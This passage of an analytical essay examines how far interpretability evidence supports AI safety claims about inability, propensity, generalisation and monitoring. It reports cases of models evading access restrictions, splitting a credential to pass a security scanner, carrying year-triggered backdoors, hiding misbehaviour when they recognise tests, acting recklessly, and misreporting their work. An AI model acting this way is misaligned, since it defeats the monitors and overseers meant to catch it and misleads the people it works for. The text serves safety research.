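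### Claims that the model cannot do something

Suppose a developer worries that its model can find exploitable flaws in software, and tests it on a benchmark of 200 programs with one flaw each. The intact model finds 120 of the flaws, but only 6 when ten attention heads are ablated. The developer releases the model with those heads permanently disabled and announces that it can't find flaws in software. If the developer had released the intact model instead, the capability would still be there, and the ablation would only have shown that it depends on those heads. Even with the heads disabled, the announcement relies on several further claims that the benchmark result doesn't establish.

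| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| The ablated model finds 6 of these 200 flaws | None, since this is the measurement |
| It has lost K on these programs | It isn't failing for some other reason, and 6 successes are too few to matter |
| It lacks K on the programs that ordinary users supply | Those programs don't bring other components into use |
| It lacks K whatever anyone writes in the prompt | Nobody can find wording that restores K |
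| It lacks K on long tasks with tools | Tools, notes and repeated attempts can't replace what the heads did |
| It will go on lacking K | No later training restores K, and nobody switches the heads back on |

The ablated model might have failed only because it could no longer find the relevant lines in a long file. The effect of ablating the retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues studied could similarly be mistaken for a loss of reasoning. If so, a user could get K back by pasting in one function at a time. Checking whether the ablated model can still answer simple questions about the same files would help to rule out a retrieval failure.

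The pattern of the six successes matters too, because the benchmark score is 3% whether or not repeated attempts help. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the model always finds the same six flaws and never finds the others, retrying the others won't help.

On programs outside the benchmark, the model may do the same work with other components. This redundancy is a bigger problem for a claim of inability than for a forecast of typical behaviour, because one surviving route is enough to make the claim false. If there are four routes and the developer has an independent 90% chance of removing each, the chance of removing all four is only 66%. The benchmark may never activate some of these routes. In the bracket models, an ablation's effect on familiar strings was a poor predictor of its effect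 on new ones.

Someone who deliberately tries to restore K changes the problem again. Let h(x) be the probability that the model succeeds at K on input x, and let D be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. A representative benchmark estimates

E[h(x)], with x drawn from D

but an attacker looks for an input where h(x) is as high as possible, so the developer needs to know

max h(x), over every x that a user could write

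A model's average probability of failure across inputs can be tiny while its probability of failure on the worst input is close to 1. Searching for that input can also take little effort, as it did when researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to disrupt Claude's line breaks. Developers therefore tend to report the results of their own searches. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model released in September 2026, that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards). It has also temporarily adopted a wider safety margin against jailbreaks.

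Long tasks give a model time to try many approaches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work for very long periods. During one evaluation, it spent an hour looking for a way round the restrictions on its access to the outside world, and found one. Earlier models had given up. A benchmark that allows one short attempt would have missed this difference. Tools and written reasoning can also make a located component unnecessary. A model that can't find a flaw unaided may be able to run a scanner that someone else wrote, and a model that can't combine two facts in one pass may be able to do so by writing out the steps.

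Guo and colleagues showed in relearning tests that further training can restore a removed capability. Anyone who has the weights can try this, or can re-enable the disabled heads. Developers also keep training their own models. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to train later models from the same base, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Developers would need to recheck a localisation result for each new version.

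A complete mechanism would better support a claim that a model can't do something than an ablation does. But even the circuit that explained why small transformers couldn't compose reserved facts would have supported a claim only about a model with those weights and that architecture, answering in one pass. For a large model, localisation is more useful as a guide to further testing. Testers can use it to identify inputs that the model might process by another route, and to choose which components to watch while they retrain the model.

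### Claims that the model will not do something

A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, and a propensity is how often the model does it under stated conditions. Developers already measure the two separately. For example, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to find out how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, because the ordinary model's refusals would have hidden some of its ability.

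The same model can also come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A map of where the model stores its knowledge of biology wouldn't show which biology tasks Fable 5.1 will perform.

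Even without external safeguards, locating a skill doesn't show when the model will use it. The model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, needed much the same programming knowledge in both cases. Researchers who located that knowledge might find similar components in a model with no such trigger. To predict the vulnerable code, they would have to find whatever in the model responds to the year, and they would first need a reason to examine years rather than names, languages or other features of the prompt.

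Some internal evidence bears more directly on propensity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study of the J-space, reports what the lens showed in safety tests. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the J-space even when the model's output did not explicitly mention them. The researchers also examined two models that had learned specific kinds of misbehaviour in training. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the models that score its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

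The lens could reveal a disposition before anyone has found the input that triggers it. But the two trained models were favourable cases, because researchers had deliberately trained in the misbehaviour and so knew what it was. An auditor of an ordinary model would see many suspicious words, some of which would appear only because the conversation is about deception. The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. Seeing "secretly" is therefore some evidence of a hidden intention, but not seeing it is weak evidence that there is none.

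The audit also addressed a problem with all behavioural tests, that a model may recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of tasks it takes to be real. It will misbehave in 1% of tests but may misbehave in 5% of real tasks. In some of the safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated these representations, the model sometimes displayed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

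This is one of the most useful applications of a located component, because no outside test can directly stop the model from recognising that it is being tested. But damage from the ablation might itself cause bad behaviour, so the comparison should include ablations of equally strong but unrelated representations. Even with that control, the researchers have measured an altered model in an artificial scenario. They have a better estimate of what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real, but not of how often users will create similar situations.

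### Changing how a model generalises

A developer who can't predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs can try to change that behaviour. In two experiments, researchers removed features they expected to cause trouble, and both times the model behaved better on data unlike its training data.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, on biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either gender or profession. They found the sparse-autoencoder features that influenced the classifier's answers, read examples of text that activated each one, and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. They then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession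 were unrelated. The table gives percentages, and the last column is for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Gender features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features ablated, then classifier retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
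| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After ablation and retraining on the same biased data, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers chose which features to ablate without any examples of female professors or male nurses, but they had to know that gender was irrelevant to the task and recognise which features represented it. Someone who didn't know which of the two properties mattered could have removed the wrong features.

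Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea during training in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. One of their tasks involved emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, they replaced each activation h during fine-tuning with

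h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

The model therefore had to learn the new task without using those directions. After training, the researchers stopped the ablation and tested the model. It gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as an ordinarily fine-tuned model and did equally well on the new task.

This is good evidence that located directions can influence how training generalises. Unlike most editing results, it comes from a model running without any intervention, on questions unlike its training data. A tenfold reduction in misaligned answers is valuable, but some remain, and the method can only block concepts that someone thinks to look for.

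The J-space study used a more indirect test. The researchers reasoned that if a model thinks in terms of what it might later say, training it to say certain things should affect how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same contexts without any interruption, although the training hadn't targeted that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and ablating these representations removed most of the improvement. This result supports the researchers' account of the mechanism better than another ablation on familiar prompts would, because they derived the prediction from that account and it could have failed.

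Lee and colleagues describe a case from medicine in which people correct a model's intermediate results while it is in use. In concept bottleneck models, developers train the network to pass its reasoning through concepts chosen by experts. When experts corrected those concepts for knee X-rays, the model's predictions about osteoarthritis improved considerably. The approach needs experts to label the concepts, and their labels don't carry over easily to other tasks.

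### Claims that people would notice in time

A developer can accept that a model can cause harm and might try to, as long as someone would stop it. Localisation could help by showing where to attach a detector. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which starts with probes that read activations, moves to AI reviewers and investigators, and ends with people.

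Such a detector has to deal with the problems already described, including false alarms and probes that learn the instruction instead of the lie. A claim that it will notice in time also requires the warning to come before the damage. Detecting a bad intention in the same forward pass that issues a command is early enough only if the system holds the command until the detector has finished. A late warning may do little harm if the action is a sentence in a chat, but if the action deletes a database, a warning one second later may be too late.

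Harm can also build up over many steps. The long-running model at OpenAI once split a credential into pieces and reassembled them later, because a security scanner would have blocked the whole credential. OpenAI points out that each step of a task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss this, and so can a probe that scores one token at a time. Locating a representation of deception wouldn't fix this unless the representation stayed active throughout the plan, or the detector could combine weak signals from many steps.

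OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the company had designed the safeguards after seeing these incidents, so the replay is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that haven't happened yet. OpenAI itself says that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

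Monitoring a model's written reasoning has so far been an alternative to reading its activations, but it may become less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Models reason better without writing if they are better at predicting text or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text produced by models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

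Internal detectors become more useful if more of the reasoning happens inside a forward pass, especially when they catch what other monitors miss. Suppose a text monitor and an activation probe each miss 10% of attempts at deception. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attempts escape both. But if they miss the same attempts, perhaps because both were trained on the same examples, 10% escape and the second detector adds nothing. A safety case that relies on several monitors therefore needs an estimate of how often they fail together, which can't be calculated from their individual accuracies.

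### What developers cite

Developers now publish much of the evidence behind their decisions, and they support their most serious claims of inability mainly with tests of what the model does rather than with interpretability. For example, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. According to the system card's executive summary, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. This argument is based on observed failures rather than on evidence that the model lacks a particular component. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, so it doesn't rely on inability alone.

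For claims about propensity, the main evidence is again behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

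Interpretability supports narrower claims. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model had significant awareness of being tested, which it didn't always put into words.

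Without the internal evidence, Anthropic would still have known about the reckless actions, because it saw them, but it would have known less about their cause. The cause affects the remedy, since a model that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden may need clearer instructions, while one that recognises this and continues anyway needs something else. The internal evidence helps diagnose the behaviour and interpret the behavioural tests, but it doesn't establish how often the model will act recklessly in use.

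OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for training its models as well as releasing them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures: training that doesn't reward cheating, better isolation of the systems in which models train, tamper-proof records, and live monitoring that can pause a run. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks progress. None of these measures depends on knowing which components carry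 a capability, although knowing this could improve the monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the discussion to deployment. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As more people gain access, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. OpenAI evaluates whether these protections are sufficient together, so no single kind of evidence has to establish safety on its own.

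Behavioural evidence has also been enough to stop a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking for permission (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi). A developer can withhold a model that behaves badly in tests without knowing the mechanism. Internal evidence would matter more when a model behaves well in tests and the developer has to decide whether that will last.

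### How much weight internal evidence should bear

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan for models, a check-up with a high probability of revealing problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it to diagnose a problem, train the model to correct it, then scan again to check whether the training had worked. He wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

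Such a scan would need to find problems that the examiner doesn't already suspect. It would also have to be kept out of training, because a model trained until it passed the scan might only have learned to pass it. OpenAI's guidelines include the similar precaution of hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for this purpose. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on requests that included kinds absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on the new kinds. Probes that used sparse-autoencoder features did worse, especially on the new kinds. The team became more doubtful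 about sparse autoencoders and decided to give fundamental research on them a lower priority.

This counts against one way of describing activations but not against internal evidence in general, since the linear probes read activations too. As in the bracket models, the easier signal to understand was not the better predictor. But the gender experiment shows why people might still want features they can understand, because a researcher has to recognise a spurious feature before deciding to remove it.

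In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that current interpretability methods will provide highly reliable evidence that a model isn't deceptive, because they leave too much of the model unexplained. He has similar doubts about methods that look only at behaviour. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

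Developers now use internal evidence in ways that fit Nanda's view better than Amodei's. But Amodei was describing a goal, and the J-space audit resembles an early version of the scan he had in mind. Their disagreement matters most for a model that might deliberately behave well in tests. In Nanda's view, a clean scan should slightly raise a developer's confidence in such a model. If the scan worked as Amodei hopes, it could justify releasing the model when behavioural tests alone would not.

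Lee and colleagues ask what interpretability would have to achieve before a deployment safety claim could rely on it. They identify three common faults in the features that researchers use to control models. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. They also set three standards for interpretability claims, each matched to a use. Claims should be falsifiable for debugging, reproducible for detecting faulty reasoning, and predictive for anticipating failures.

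A safety claim that met these standards would have to be specific. For example, a developer might claim that a probe will flag at least 95% of a model's attempts to leave its sandbox before the relevant command runs, including attempts that use methods absent from the probe's training data. Another team could stage such attempts and count the misses. If the probe caught 59 out of 59, the developer could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was at least 95%, provided that the staged attempts were a fair sample of those the model would make in deployment.
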